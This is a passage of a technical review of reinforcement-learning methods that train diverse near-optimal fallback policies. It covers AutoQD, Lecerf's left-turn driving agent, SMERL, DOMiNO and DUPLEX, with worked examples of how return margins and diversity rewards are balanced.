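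Hand-set descriptors require knowledge of the task and miss any difference the designer left out. If two gaits have the same foot contacts but only one swings the arms, both fall in the same cell and the search keeps just one of them. The search also keeps the best policy in each cell even if its return is low, so anyone who wants fallbacks within a return margin has to filter the collection.

*AutoQD* derives its descriptors automatically, using 100 features of the form cos(v · x + b), where x combines the state and the action, and v and b are random. A policy's embedding is the discounted average of these features, so it is a form of expected features. The cosines preserve information that an average position loses. In the detour example, let −1 and 1 stand for the two detours and 0 for the central path. The average position is 0 for both policies, but with v = 1 and b = 0, the average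 cosine is about 0.54 for the policy that takes the detours and 1 for the policy that takes the central path. With enough random features and sampled episodes, the distance between two embeddings closely approximates a distance between occupancies that is zero only if the occupancies are identical.

The method then finds the few directions in which the embeddings vary most, giving more weight to policies with high returns. Each policy's coordinates along these directions become its descriptors. The method recalculates the directions several times as the search finds new policies.

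*AutoQD* compares this method with the same search using hand-set descriptors on six simulated robots. One score is calculated by dividing behaviour into cells according to the hand-set descriptors and adding up the return of the best policy in each cell. The automatic descriptors scored higher on all six robots, even though the other search used the same descriptors as the score. For a four-legged robot, the total was about 3.6 million with automatic descriptors and 1.8 million with hand-set ones. Each result is an average over only three random seeds.

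On a two-legged walker, the automatic descriptors overemphasised the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. On HalfCheetah, the search found many ways of sliding forward with small joint movements, but they were slow. This is probably because stable, simple behaviours are easy to find early in the search, and the descriptors then concentrate on variations of them. The method also has a scale, like σ in the measure by Fu and colleagues, that determines how far apart two states must be to count as different.

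### Choosing the features

Every such measure depends on its inputs. Even a change of units can alter the result, because recording a position in centimetres instead of metres makes its differences count a hundred times as much. Zahavy and colleagues warn that raw features may not lead to meaningful differences when the observations are camera images. They tested an alternative on a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand. They replaced the joint positions and velocities with an embedding, the numbers that part of the agent's network computes from them. The table gives the average diversity over 20 random seeds.

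| Features used in training | Diversity measured in observations | Diversity measured in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 1.21 | 2.14 |
| Learned embedding | 1.01 | 2.35 |

The two columns have different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. Policies trained on the embedding were 17 per cent less diverse in the raw observations than policies trained on those observations. Policies trained on the raw observations were 9 per cent less diverse in the embedding than policies trained on it. Choosing one over the other made a fairly small difference here, but the embedding was computed from the same joint data, so the test does not show how well an embedding of camera images would work.

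Other methods change how much each part of the state counts toward the difference between policies. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) replaces ordinary distance with a learned one that gives more weight to things that are hard to control, such as objects, than to things that are easy to control, such as the robot's own joints. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes DUSDi, which makes policies differ in chosen variables while reducing their differences in the others.

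Fu and colleagues found that a diversity measure can rank policies wrongly even when the differences in behaviour are easy to see. They first scored diversity in football by how widely the visited states were spread. Four policies that always passed to the same player scored higher (0.0397) than four with different passing routes (0.0378), because the score depended more on where players stood than on where the ball went, so they counted passing routes instead.

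They could correct the measure because they knew what kind of difference they wanted. An agent preparing for an unknown environment shift does not know what kind it will need. Gaits with very different foot contacts may all depend on the same knee motor, so none of them helps when that motor fails. Two gaits that look almost the same may load different motors, but a measure of foot contact would treat one as redundant.

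This weakens one of the main advantages of a policy set over domain randomisation: nobody has to predict how the environment will change. Suppose the agent in the forest can keep two policies and measures difference by the distance between routes. Route B runs 200 metres from A, and route C runs 100 metres from it. All three are within the return margin, so the agent keeps A and B, and loses both when the bridge they share collapses. A feature that recorded bridge crossings could have led it to keep C, which avoids the bridge, but a designer would probably only include that feature after considering that the bridge might fail.

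## Learning a fallback for a left turn in traffic by penalising similar behaviour

Lecerf and colleagues trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic. The car can speed up and cross ahead of the first oncoming car, or slow down and cross through a gap. Crossing first is quicker, so ordinary training settles on it. The researchers wanted the car to learn the slower turn as well, in case crossing first became too dangerous.

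Lecerf had already seen the slower turn disappear during training. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Lecerf, 2022), describes a network that predicted the distribution of returns at a similar junction instead of only the average. Its predictions first formed two clusters, one for crossing in front of the first oncoming car and one for crossing behind it. By the end of training, only the cluster for the crossing with the higher return remained.

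### The simulated junction

The car approaches at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the oncoming cars keep to that speed throughout. The car's path through the turn is fixed, so the agent controls only its speed. At each step it chooses one of six accelerations: −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second squared. It observes its own position and speed, and the position and estimated time to collision of the three nearest oncoming cars.

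The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step and 5 for a collision, so a collision is as bad as 50 steps of delay. On average, the agent gains from saving one step if doing so carries less than a 2 per cent risk of a collision.

The agent learns by double Q-learning. A neural network Q estimates the return that would follow each of the six accelerations, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

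r + γ Q′(s′, a*),

where a* is the action with the highest estimate in s′, and Q′ is an older copy of the network. Simpler versions use the same estimates to choose a* and to value it, so they favour actions that the network happens to overrate. Valuing a* with a separate copy reduces this bias. The agent also keeps a memory of past steps, so that it can learn from each one several times.

### What counts as a fallback

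Lecerf and colleagues require a fallback to be within the return margin ε and to visit states at a distance D of at least d from those visited by every other policy in the set.

For tasks with a definite goal, the return condition can be replaced by one that accepts any policy that reaches the goal, which at a junction means crossing without a collision. This version is safer for driving. Under the original condition with ε = 1, a policy as quick as the optimal one could crash in almost 20 per cent of episodes and still be within the margin, because crashing in 20 per cent of episodes lowers the average return by 0.2 × 5 = 1. Lecerf adds that ε can be very large if the aim is to reach the goal, since a slow crossing is still valid.

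The training algorithm penalises the fallback for similar behaviour but does not enforce ε or d, so the designer has to choose a penalty that leads to a policy meeting both conditions.

### Training the agents in order

The algorithm keeps an ordered list of agents, each with its own policy and memory. The main agent comes first and learns from the ordinary rewards alone, so the search for fallbacks does not distort the optimal policy. Every other agent pays a penalty for behaving like any of the agents before it. In each round, every agent in turn does the following:

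1. It plays one episode with its current policy.
2. It compares the states it visited with those in the memories of the agents before it.
3. It adds a penalty for each comparison to the last reward of the episode.
4. It stores the episode in its own memory and learns from it.

With N fallbacks, each round takes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons, or 15 for five fallbacks. Lecerf and colleagues expect N to stay small and trained one fallback in this experiment.

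The penalty for resembling an earlier agent is

−w / (D + δ),

where w is the diversity weight and δ keeps the penalty finite when D is zero. After a rough search, they chose w = 1 and δ = 0.1.

The agent receives the penalty only once per episode because, as Lecerf explains, a penalty at every step would add up over longer episodes. At the junction, this would discourage the fallback agent from slowing down, which is the alternative it needs to find.

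While the main agent is learning, the behaviour that the fallback agent must avoid keeps changing. To make this target more stable, the algorithm averages over the last 100 samples in the main agent's memory, and the fallback agent starts training only when that memory is full. Lecerf did not study other schedules in detail, such as finishing the main agent's training before starting the fallback's.

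### Comparing speeds

To calculate D, Lecerf and colleagues compare how often each agent drives at each speed:

D = ∫ |p₁(v) − p₂(v)| dv,

where p₁(v) and p₂(v) are the densities of speed v for the two agents. Suppose the main agent spends half its time between 20 and 24 metres per second and the other half above 24. The fallback agent also spends half its time between 20 and 24, with the same spread of speeds, but the other half below 20. The shared half cancels out, and D is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the densities are identical, D is 0. If the agents have no speeds in common, D is 2, however far apart their speeds are.

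Speed is a sensible feature here because both agents follow the same path. But the density ignores the order in which speeds occur, a limitation that Lecerf acknowledges. Suppose two cars start 100 metres from the point where they cross the oncoming lane. One drives at 25 metres per second for five seconds and then at 15 for five seconds, while the other does the reverse. Their speed densities are identical, so D is 0. The first car reaches the crossing point after four seconds and the second after six, and an oncoming car travels 40 metres in between. The first car could therefore cross in front of an oncoming car and the second behind it, yet the second would still get the maximum penalty for similarity.

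### What copying costs

The table shows the penalty for w = 1 and δ = 0.1.

| Difference in speeds (D) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −1.11 |
| 1.4 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.48 |

Copying the main agent exactly would incur a similarity penalty of 10, twice the penalty for a collision. If the fallback agent had to choose between copying and crashing, it would do better to crash at speeds that the main agent never uses. The collision penalty of 5 and a similarity penalty of 0.48 would total 5.48, before step penalties. Training therefore produces a useful fallback only if the agent finds a way to cross that is both different and safe. A safe crossing with D = 1.4 would incur a similarity penalty of only 0.67, plus the penalty for any extra steps.

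In the experiment, the penalty for copying was probably never this large. Episodes vary a little, so even the main agent's latest episode differs from the average in its own memory. Lecerf and colleagues calculated the main agent's penalty against its own memory for comparison, and the penalties they plotted for both agents range from about −3.5 to −0.5. A penalty of −3.5 corresponds to a D of about 0.19, so a safe near-copy would still have been better than a crash.

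A larger weight could reverse that. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022), a follow-up with the same penalty formula, used w = 3. At D = 0.19, a near-copy would then be penalised by about 10.3, compared with 6.43 for a crash at completely different speeds.

### A sign error in the return condition

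The fallback agent learns from a reward that includes the penalty, so its estimated return is lower than its return on the task. Lecerf and colleagues adjust the return condition for this, but their printed formula has the wrong sign.

Let P be the total penalty, which is never positive, and let R_P(π) = R(π) + P be the return with the penalty included. The original condition, R(π*) − R(π) < ε, is then equivalent to

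R(π*) − R_P(π) < ε − P.

Since P is negative, the right-hand side is larger than ε. The margin has to widen to make up for the penalty, but the printed formula has ε + P, which narrows it.

For example, suppose ε is 1, the fallback's task return is 0.5 below the optimum, and P is −0.67. With the penalty included, the return is 1.17 below the optimum. The corrected formula allows a gap of 1.67, so it accepts this fallback, but the printed formula allows only 0.33 and rejects it. The printed formula would reject even a fallback with the optimal task return, because the penalty alone would lower its return by 0.67.

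Lecerf's thesis repeats the error. The training algorithm never checks this condition, so the error does not affect the policies in the experiment. But anyone using the formula to filter policies could discard good fallbacks.

### What the two agents learned

Lecerf and colleagues trained each agent for 300,000 steps. For roughly the first 50,000 steps, the agents behaved similarly, mainly because both were still exploring at random. The main agent then learned to accelerate and cross ahead of the oncoming cars, while the fallback agent learned to slow down and cross between them.

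The fallback agent improved more slowly at first, probably because its penalty kept changing. But it reached its best score before the main agent, which took about 200,000 steps. Crossing ahead of the traffic was the harder manoeuvre to find by exploration.

The result depends on the diversity weight w. Lecerf and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and measured D over the last 100 episodes of training. D jumped when w passed a critical value. They concluded that any threshold d between about 0.8 and 1.4 would separate the two ways of crossing.

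A rough calculation shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose D is 0.6 if the fallback agent also crosses ahead of the traffic and 1.4 if it crosses between the cars, which takes four more steps. The penalties are 1.43w and 0.67w, and the extra steps reduce the reward by 0.4. The slower crossing is better when 0.76w is more than 0.4, or when w is just over 0.5. The agent cannot arrive halfway between the two crossings because an oncoming car is in the way, so its best policy changes all at once.

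The clear range for d may be specific to this junction. In a task with many intermediate behaviours, D might increase gradually with w, and the designer would have to decide where one behaviour ends and another begins.

Very large weights could make crashing worthwhile again. At w = 100, the penalty is about 67 for D = 1.4 and 48 for D = 2. An agent that crashed to make its speeds completely different would reduce its penalty by 19 and lose only 5 for the collision. The graph of results for different weights shows only D, so reckless driving could look as good there as a safe fallback.

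Even at w = 1, increasing D from 1.4 to 2 saves 0.19, enough to offset a 3.8 per cent risk of collision. Lecerf and colleagues do not report how often either agent crashed.

### Enlarging the first oncoming car

To test the fallback, Lecerf and colleagues increased the collision radius of the first oncoming car by 50 per cent. The simulator registers a collision when another car comes within this radius. The main agent crossed just ahead of that car, so its usual manoeuvre now ended in a collision. The fallback still crossed safely. In their plots, the optimal policy's expected return ranged from about −0.7 to −0.1 before the change and from about −5 to −1 after it.

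The larger radius was meant to represent a less reliable sensor, since a car that might be several metres from its measured position should be given more room. But the agents still received accurate positions. The test changed the consequences of driving close to the car, so it was more like the fallen tree in the forest than a degraded sensor. The fallback kept its return because its path stayed outside the larger radius.

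A real sensor fault would also affect the fallback's observations. An agent that crosses between two cars has to judge the position of both, and heavy rain could make both measurements less accurate. The experiment enlarged the radius of only one car. Suppose that two cars are 60 metres apart and the turn requires 15 metres of clearance from each, which leaves a space of 30 metres. Increasing the clearance by 50 per cent reduces that space to 22.5 metres if the increase applies to one car, and to 15 metres if it applies to both.

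Lecerf's simulator can add random errors to the observed positions. In an earlier experiment, an agent that trained with such errors learned to drive more cautiously and avoid the uncertain area altogether. This supports the idea that slowing down is a sensible response to poor sensors. However, the fallback agent had not trained with these errors.

The simulated car also executes every acceleration exactly, and Lecerf leaves realistic vehicle dynamics to future work. The optimal policy enters a left turn at 72 km/h and accelerates, which would be unrealistic at an ordinary junction.

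In this experiment, the car could not switch to the fallback automatically, but the follow-up adds a controller that does this. Switching in the middle of a turn is harder than choosing a policy at the start, because the car may already be going too fast to stop.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a driving planner that addresses this problem without learning a fallback in advance. Before each move, the planner checks that the car would still have a safe trajectory afterwards, wherever the other vehicles might go. If it would not, the car follows the safe trajectory from the previous step. A car that starts with a safe trajectory therefore always has one, as long as the planner never underestimates where other vehicles can go. In practice, the planner uses traffic rules to narrow down where they might go, so a driver who breaks those rules could invalidate the guarantee.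 The learned fallback needs no such predictions during training, but it is not guaranteed to be safe.

### Whether a different path is likely to survive

Lecerf and colleagues intend the distance condition to maximise the chance that a change leaves at least one policy almost unaffected. This depends on changes being local, which Lecerf calls a hypothesis. The experiment with the larger radius tested only one change, in a place where the optimal policy drove and the fallback did not.

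Two very different policies can still fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose each policy has a 10 per cent chance of failing after a change. If the failures are independent, both policies fail in 1 per cent of cases. If fog causes every failure and always affects both policies, they fail together in 10 per cent of cases, and the fallback is useless. D could be 2 in either case, because it depends only on how the policies behaved in training.

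Lecerf himself criticises the method for learning different policies blindly, "in the hope that they will be useful". He gives the example of someone who usually walks in just a shirt because it is sunny, but wants a plan in case it rains. Taking an umbrella and going without the shirt both differ from the usual walk, so both could meet the distance condition, but only the umbrella would help in the rain.

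He suggests looking for a likely change in the environment first. If μ is the training environment, the agent would look for a plausible alternative μ′ whose optimal policy is sufficiently different:

D(π*_μ, π*_μ′) ≥ d.

It would then keep π*_μ′ as the fallback. This would rule out going without a shirt, unless that was the best response to some plausible change in the weather. But, as with domain randomisation, someone would have to decide which changes were plausible and find a way to train the agent under them.

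## How training keeps diverse policies within the return margin

At the left turn, nothing in the training kept the fallback within the return margin. Other methods build the margin into training by reweighting the task and diversity rewards as a policy's return rises or falls.

The task reward and the diversity reward often conflict. The optimal policy spends its time in the states with the highest task reward, so policies trained to differ from it tend to spend time in worse states. Suppose a robot is rewarded for keeping its head high. Crouching would make a fallback differ from the optimal policy, but it would also lose most of the reward. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reports cases where the diversity reward was in effect the negative of the task reward. In such cases, a good method should produce policies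 that do the task in similar ways, because policies that differ but fail at the task are useless as fallbacks.

In the formulas below, r_task is the task reward for one step and r_div is the diversity reward. R is the policy's return on the task alone, and R* is the optimal return.

### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest rule adds the two rewards with a fixed weight:

r_task + w · r_div.

The trouble is that a small change in w can move the best policy from one extreme to the other. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 by walking normally and 700 by hopping on one leg. A fallback policy hops in a share p of its episodes and walks normally in the rest, so its return is 1,000 − 300p. If the diversity measure is the squared distance between expected features, as in DOMiNO, the fallback's diversity grows with p². With the scale set so that constant hopping scores 1, the weighted sum is

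1,000 − 300p + wp².

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is always at one end. If w is below 300, the best policy never hops. If w is above 300, it always hops, and its return is 700. With an optimality ratio of 0.9, the fallback could hop in a third of its episodes and still average a return of 900, but no value of w leads to that policy.

A sum with a fixed weight w can still lead to a compromise if the robot has a suitable gait in between. If it can also limp, with a return of 920 and a diversity of 0.5, limping is the best choice for any w between 160 and 440. The designer would have to find this range by trial and error, and it would shift whenever the scale of either reward changed.

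### SMERL's threshold

In SMERL, Kumar and colleagues add the diversity reward only if the return is within the margin:

r_task + w · r_div if R ≥ R* − ε, and r_task otherwise.

The formula refers to a policy's expected return, but the algorithm uses the total task reward from a single episode. If that total is at least R* − ε, every step of the episode also earns the diversity reward. In an environment with randomness, a policy that averages 880 could pass a threshold of 900 in a lucky episode and earn the diversity reward for that episode.

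Within the margin, the diversity reward can be much larger than the task reward. Kumar and colleagues used w = 10 and five policies for their simulated robots. A policy that the discriminator always recognises receives an unweighted diversity reward of about 1.61 per step, which comes to about 3,200 over a 200-step episode after weighting. The best policy in one of their sets for a two-legged walker earned a task return of about 894. When they added the same two rewards without a threshold, the best of the four weights they tried was 0.5. SMERL could use a weight twenty times as large because its threshold removes the diversity reward from policies whose task return is too low.

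The threshold also makes some fallbacks hard to reach. Policies get no diversity reward until they are nearly optimal, so they may all learn the same solution first and diverge only afterwards. Suppose thick undergrowth separates two forest paths. If a policy starts to drift from one path towards the other, it enters the undergrowth, its return falls below the threshold, and the diversity reward stops. The task reward alone then leads it back to the first path.

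The rule does not guarantee that every policy will be within the margin. Kumar and colleagues list the training returns of the five policies from one training run on each robot. The walker's returns were 894, 856, 855, 854 and 794. If the best return is taken as the optimum, a 10 per cent margin allows anything above about 805, so one policy falls just short. For HalfCheetah, which had to reach a goal, the returns were −72, −77, −86, −87 and −133, and a 10 per cent margin around the best includes only the first two. The −133 may be partly bad luck, since the same policy scored between −72 and −88 with obstacles of various heights.

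Zahavy and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which they call Reverse SMERL:

w · r_div if R ≥ ρR*, and r_task + w · r_div otherwise.

This rule always includes the diversity reward and adds the task reward only when the return is below the threshold. Training therefore doesn't reward a policy above the threshold for increasing its return further. The printed objective for this rule has a sign error because it adds the shortfall in return to the quantity being maximised, but the reward formula is correct.

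### Adding policies one at a time

Diverse Successive Policies, the method in the 2021 paper by Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, treats the return limit as a constraint. It builds the set in order:

1. Train the first policy on the task reward alone, and use its average reward to set R*.
2. Compute a diversity reward from the expected features of the policies already in the set.
3. Train a new policy to earn as much of this diversity reward as possible, subject to R ≥ ρR*.
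4. Estimate the new policy's expected features, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for problems with constraints. The multiplier is a number m that sets the price of falling short of the limit. Training raises m while the policy's return is too low and lowers it while the return is above the limit. To keep the combined reward within fixed bounds, the method converts m into a share u between 0 and 1 and uses

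u · r_task + (1 − u) · r_div, where u = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

After every few steps, the algorithm adjusts m to reduce

u · (R − ρR*).

If R is above ρR*, this quantity is positive, and reducing it means lowering u, which puts more weight on diversity. If R is below ρR*, reducing the quantity means raising u, which puts more weight on the task. The paper's text mistakenly states that a decreasing multiplier puts more emphasis on the task reward, which contradicts the formula. The later DOMiNO paper describes the effect correctly.

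An extra term keeps u away from 0 and 1. Early in training, a policy may miss the limit for a long time, which pushes u towards 1. The derivative of u with respect to m is u(1 − u), which is 0.25 at u = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at u = 0.99, so without the extra term the multiplier could take a long time to fall once the policy had improved.

Zahavy and colleagues tested the method with ρ = 0.9 on a simulated two-legged walker. One set of eight policies included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, and stamping. Across the standing and walking tasks, all but one of the policies met the limit. A simulated dog learned several ways of standing on three legs, whereas without a diversity reward it always stood on four. The researchers judged diversity only by watching the results, because they doubted that any single measure would be adequate.

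Training the policies one at a time gives each new policy a fixed target, which the fallback agent at the junction did not have. But each policy needs its own training run, and early choices limit later ones. For example, if the near-optimal gaits lie on a line from 0 to 10 and the optimal one is at 0, adding the gait farthest from those already chosen gives 10, then 5, then either 2.5 or 7.5, so the smallest gap is 2.5. Four policies trained together could spread out to 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, with gaps of about 3.3.

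### A separate multiplier for each policy

DOMiNO trains all its policies at the same time, as a single latent-conditioned policy with a separate multiplier mᵢ for each index. Policy i receives

uᵢ · r_task + (1 − uᵢ) · r_div,

where uᵢ depends on mᵢ as before. The first policy is an exception, because it never receives any diversity reward. Every other policy starts with uᵢ = 0.5, and from then on its share depends on whether its own average return is above or below the limit. One policy can therefore concentrate on recovering its return while another is free to become more distinctive.

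The network estimates future task reward and future diversity reward separately, and the algorithm then combines the two estimates. Zahavy and colleagues found this more stable than a single estimate of the mixed reward, because the two rewards can have very different scales.

A multiplier tends to push a policy's return down to the limit, because the weight keeps moving towards diversity while the return is above ρR* and usually stops only when it reaches roughly ρR*. A designer who sets ρ = 0.9 should therefore expect fallbacks that earn about 10 per cent less than the optimal return, even if some different behaviour would have earned only 2 per cent less. SMERL's rule always keeps the task reward at full weight, although a large w can have much the same effect as a multiplier.

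The variant of DOMiNO with a target distance can avoid part of this cost, because its diversity reward falls to zero at the target.

### DUPLEX's sliding scale

Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, tried Lagrange multipliers in a realistic racing game and found the results unsatisfactory. Their method, DUPLEX, instead multiplies the diversity reward by two factors:

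b · c · r_div.

The factor b is a smooth version of SMERL's threshold. It depends on how far the policy's return is above or below a share β of the optimal return:

b = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where x = (R − βR*)/R*.

b is 0.5 at R = βR*, rises towards 1 as R increases, and falls towards 0 as R decreases. The steepness k determines how quickly b changes. With a very large k, the rule would be almost the same as SMERL's threshold.

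The factor c adjusts the scale of the diversity reward to that of the task reward. It moves gradually towards

(1 − ρ) · |average task value / average diversity value|,

where the averages are over all policies in the set. Suppose the policies average 900 on the task and 3 in diversity reward. With ρ = 0.9, c approaches 0.1 × 300 = 30, which makes the average diversity reward worth 90, or a tenth of the task return. A designer who changes the features, or moves to a different task, does not need to find a new weight.

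SMERL and DOMiNO each have one limit, while DUPLEX has two settings. The ratio ρ controls how much weight the diversity reward gets, and β controls where that reward fades out.

### The same two policies under each rule

Suppose the optimal return is 1,000 and both ρ and β are 0.9, so the limit is 900. One policy earns 880 and another earns 920.

SMERL adds the diversity reward only when a policy's return reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 900, policies with returns of 880 and 899 receive no diversity reward, while those with returns of 901 and 920 receive all of it.

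With multipliers, the current return determines which way the balance moves, but the balance also depends on earlier updates. Suppose both policies start with u = 0.5. For the policy at 880, the slope of u · (R − 900) with respect to m is 0.25 × (−20) = −5, so a descent step of size 0.01 raises m by 0.05 and u to about 0.512. For the policy at 920, the same step lowers u to about 0.488. If the returns stay at 880 and 920 for 20 updates, u reaches about 0.72 for the first policy and 0.28 for the second.

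The DUPLEX example assumes a steepness of k = 50. The policy with a return of 880 has x = −0.02, so kx = −1 and b is about 0.27. The policy with a return of 920 has kx = 1, so b is about 0.73. With the scale from the previous example, a typical total diversity reward would contribute about 24 for the first policy and 66 for the second. At a return of 800, b would be below 0.01.

| Rule | Reward at a return of 880 | Reward at a return of 920 |
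|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | r_task + w · r_div | r_task + w · r_div |
| SMERL | r_task | r_task + w · r_div |
| Reverse SMERL | r_task + w · r_div | w · r_div |
| Multiplier, after 20 updates | 0.72 r_task + 0.28 r_div | 0.28 r_task + 0.72 r_div |
| DUPLEX (diversity part only) | 0.27 c · r_div | 0.73 c · r_div |

The multiplier responds with a delay. If the policy at 920 suddenly dropped to 880, SMERL would remove its diversity reward in the next episode, and DUPLEX would reduce it as soon as the average return fell, but the multiplier would still give diversity a weight of 0.72 and would need about 20 updates to return to an even balance. However, a multiplier keeps rising as long as the shortfall lasts, so it can eventually reach a large enough weight, whatever the scale of the rewards.

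### Estimating the optimal return

All these limits depend on R*, which isn't known in advance. Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent in the same environment and used its return as an estimate. They trained only one such agent per environment, so chance variation in that run could affect the limit for the whole set of policies.

An estimate that is too high can switch off SMERL's diversity reward. Suppose the ordinary agent earns 1,000, which sets the limit at 900 for a 10 per cent margin, but the shared network for five policies never earns more than 890. No policy would then receive a diversity reward, except perhaps after a lucky episode. If the ordinary agent got stuck at 700 instead, the limit would be 630, and the set could fill with policies that earn far less than the true optimum.

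DOMiNO takes R* from its first policy, which learns from the task reward alone, and updates the estimate throughout training. This avoids a separate training run. The limit is easy to meet at first because the first policy has learned little, so the other policies can start to diverge before they all settle on the same solution. As the first policy improves, the limit rises, and policies that met it earlier may fall below it and have to improve. Zahavy and colleagues also tried using the highest return of any policy in the set, with roughly the same results, since the first policy usually had the highest return. DUPLEX also reserves one policy for the task.

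An optimality ratio only works if returns are positive. HalfCheetah's reward in the SMERL experiments was the negative distance to the goal, so its returns were negative. If the optimal return is −70, a ratio of 0.9 sets the limit at −63, which is better than the optimum, so no policy could meet it. Kumar and colleagues give their margin as ε = 0.1 times the ordinary agent's return, which has the same problem when that return is negative. The formula works if ε is a tenth of the return's absolute value, which gives a limit of −77.

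### Comparing the rules on a walker

Zahavy and colleagues compared four rules on the standing task for a two-legged walker: a fixed sum, SMERL's threshold, Reverse SMERL and DOMiNO's multipliers. Each agent learned ten policies, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. All the agents used DOMiNO's diversity reward, so the SMERL agent had SMERL's threshold but not its discriminator.

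As the weight in the fixed sum changed, the policies went quickly from being very diverse with poor returns to having good returns but little diversity, much as in the hopping example. With multipliers, the balance changed smoothly as ρ changed, and every setting gave a set of policies close to the best combination of return and diversity that any rule achieved.

SMERL's threshold could match these sets, but only with a suitable w. Zahavy and colleagues tuned w to 0.5 for sets of ten policies, and that value gave no diversity at any other set size they tried. DOMiNO's multipliers did not need retuning when the set size changed.

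These results favour the multiplier because it is easier to tune, but the final sets differ less in quality than the comparison first suggests. Zahavy and colleagues initially chose w = 0.5 for SMERL's threshold using results from the unaltered environment, the only results a designer would normally have. When they later tested more weights in altered environments, the threshold with w = 1 did about as well as DOMiNO. They consider this reasonable because both rules address the same constrained problem.

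Lowering the limit usually increased diversity on the standing task, but on the walking task some sets became less diverse as ρ fell. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that walking at half the normal reward may be less stable, so there may be fewer distinct ways to do it. Since the multiplier pushes policies down to the limit, an agent with ρ = 0.5 may end up looking for variety among poor gaits, even though good and varied gaits are still within its margin.

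### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The walker's task is simple and quick to learn. Leon and colleagues tested DUPLEX and DOMiNO in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game with realistic physics, where the agent had to drive fast laps in several styles. Each training run took at least seven days, so they report only three runs.

DUPLEX learned policies that drove differently and still set competitive lap times. DOMiNO's policies all collapsed to similar behaviour, even with ρ = 0.01, which required them to earn only 1 per cent of the target return.

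A limit that low is unlikely to have prevented diversity, because with almost any return acceptable, the multipliers should have moved nearly all the weight to the diversity reward. Leon and colleagues argue that multipliers can hold back diversity in complex environments, where an unusual behaviour may need a lot of exploration before it earns a satisfactory return. Other explanations are possible, since DUPLEX also rescales the diversity reward and DOMiNO does not.

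Another version of DUPLEX helps separate the effects of the rescaled diversity reward and the lower bound on return. Leon and colleagues set β = 0, which in effect removes the bound, because with k = 50 even a policy at 10 per cent of the target return would keep 99 per cent of its diversity reward. The most diverse policies then failed to finish the track in different ways. The diversity reward was evidently enough to make the policies differ, but they needed the bound to learn to complete the track.

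Leon and colleagues show that the policies had different best lap times, but the evidence that they had distinct driving styles is weaker, because two cars can follow the same line at different speeds. For a fallback, differences in where the policies brake or which line they take through a corner would matter more, since oil on the usual line would affect every car that follows it.

Leon and colleagues also compared the methods on a simulated walker, with five training runs each, and tried several target distances for DOMiNO. DUPLEX again reached a better combination of return and diversity. Both methods measured diversity with average features in this test, so DUPLEX's advantage probably came from its two factors.

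In a harder version, gravity and height limits varied between episodes, and DOMiNO learned neither good nor diverse policies. This failure is weaker evidence about the multiplier, because the methods here had to predict expected features with a neural network, and DUPLEX stabilises these predictions with an extra entropy term. When Leon and colleagues added the same term to another method that had failed, that method could solve the task too.

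### Why the usual convergence guarantees do not apply

Training with multipliers is guaranteed to reach the best solution for some constrained problems. The guarantee requires a convex problem, which means that the quantity to be minimised is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level. Imitating an expert by reducing the distance between two policies' expected features is convex. The guarantee does not cover increasing that distance, because the highest points of the bowl are on its rim, often in several separate places.

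For example, suppose the near-optimal gaits again lie on a line from 0 to 10, and the optimal policy is at 4. A fallback that starts at 5 moves away from the optimal policy until it reaches 10, at a distance of 6. A fallback that starts at 3 moves the other way and stops at 0, at a distance of 4. Every small change from 0 brings it closer to the optimal policy, so training does not continue to the better solution at 10.

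The discriminator's objective has the same problem. Zahavy and colleagues prove that it is also a convex function that the agent tries to maximise, even when the discriminator's probabilities are exact. They add that the local solutions may still be good, as often happens when training neural networks.

The return limit adds a further complication. In the hopping example, the best policy within the limit hops in a third of its episodes. With a multiplier m, the objective is

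p² + m(100 − 300p),

where 100 − 300p is the amount by which the return exceeds 900. This curve also bends upwards, so for every m the best choice is p = 0 or p = 1. If the agent fully retrained its policy after each change in m, it would switch between never hopping and always hopping. DOMiNO changes the policy and the multipliers a little at a time, which may be why the walker's results were smooth, but there is no proof that this always works.

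In *Diverse Policies Converge in Reward-free Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Huang and Tu (2023) give a convergence argument for training diverse policies. They assume that each update raises the set's total diversity by at least a fixed amount on average. If the total starts at 0, rises by 0.1 per update and has a target of 5, training reaches the target after about 50 updates. Convergence follows almost directly from this assumption, which leaves out the task reward. With a return limit, an update that brings a policy back within the margin can make it more like the others, so total diversity may fall.

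The guarantee of near-optimal returns that Zahavy and colleagues give for the constrained approach applies only to an exact solution. Training finds an approximate one, so a trained policy can miss the limit, as the walker policy in Diverse Successive Policies did. A designer can check the margin by running every finished policy in the training environment and discarding those that earn too little, which takes far less computation than training them.

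## How an agent picks a fallback after the environment has changed

A policy set protects an agent only if the agent notices the change and switches to a policy that still works. Training returns are a poor guide to which policy will work. Kumar and colleagues applied forces of different strengths to a joint of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and reported the returns of SMERL's five policies. The policy that did best without any force earned −72. Under a force of 300, it earned −424, while another policy earned −223. The second-best policy in training fell to −1,239, the lowest of the five. Under a force of 500, the best policy had done worst in training.

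### Trying every policy

To pick a fallback, SMERL and DOMiNO both run each of their policies in the changed environment and keep the one with the highest return. SMERL runs each of its five policies for one episode. Zahavy and colleagues ran each of DOMiNO's ten policies for ten episodes, or 100 episodes in total.

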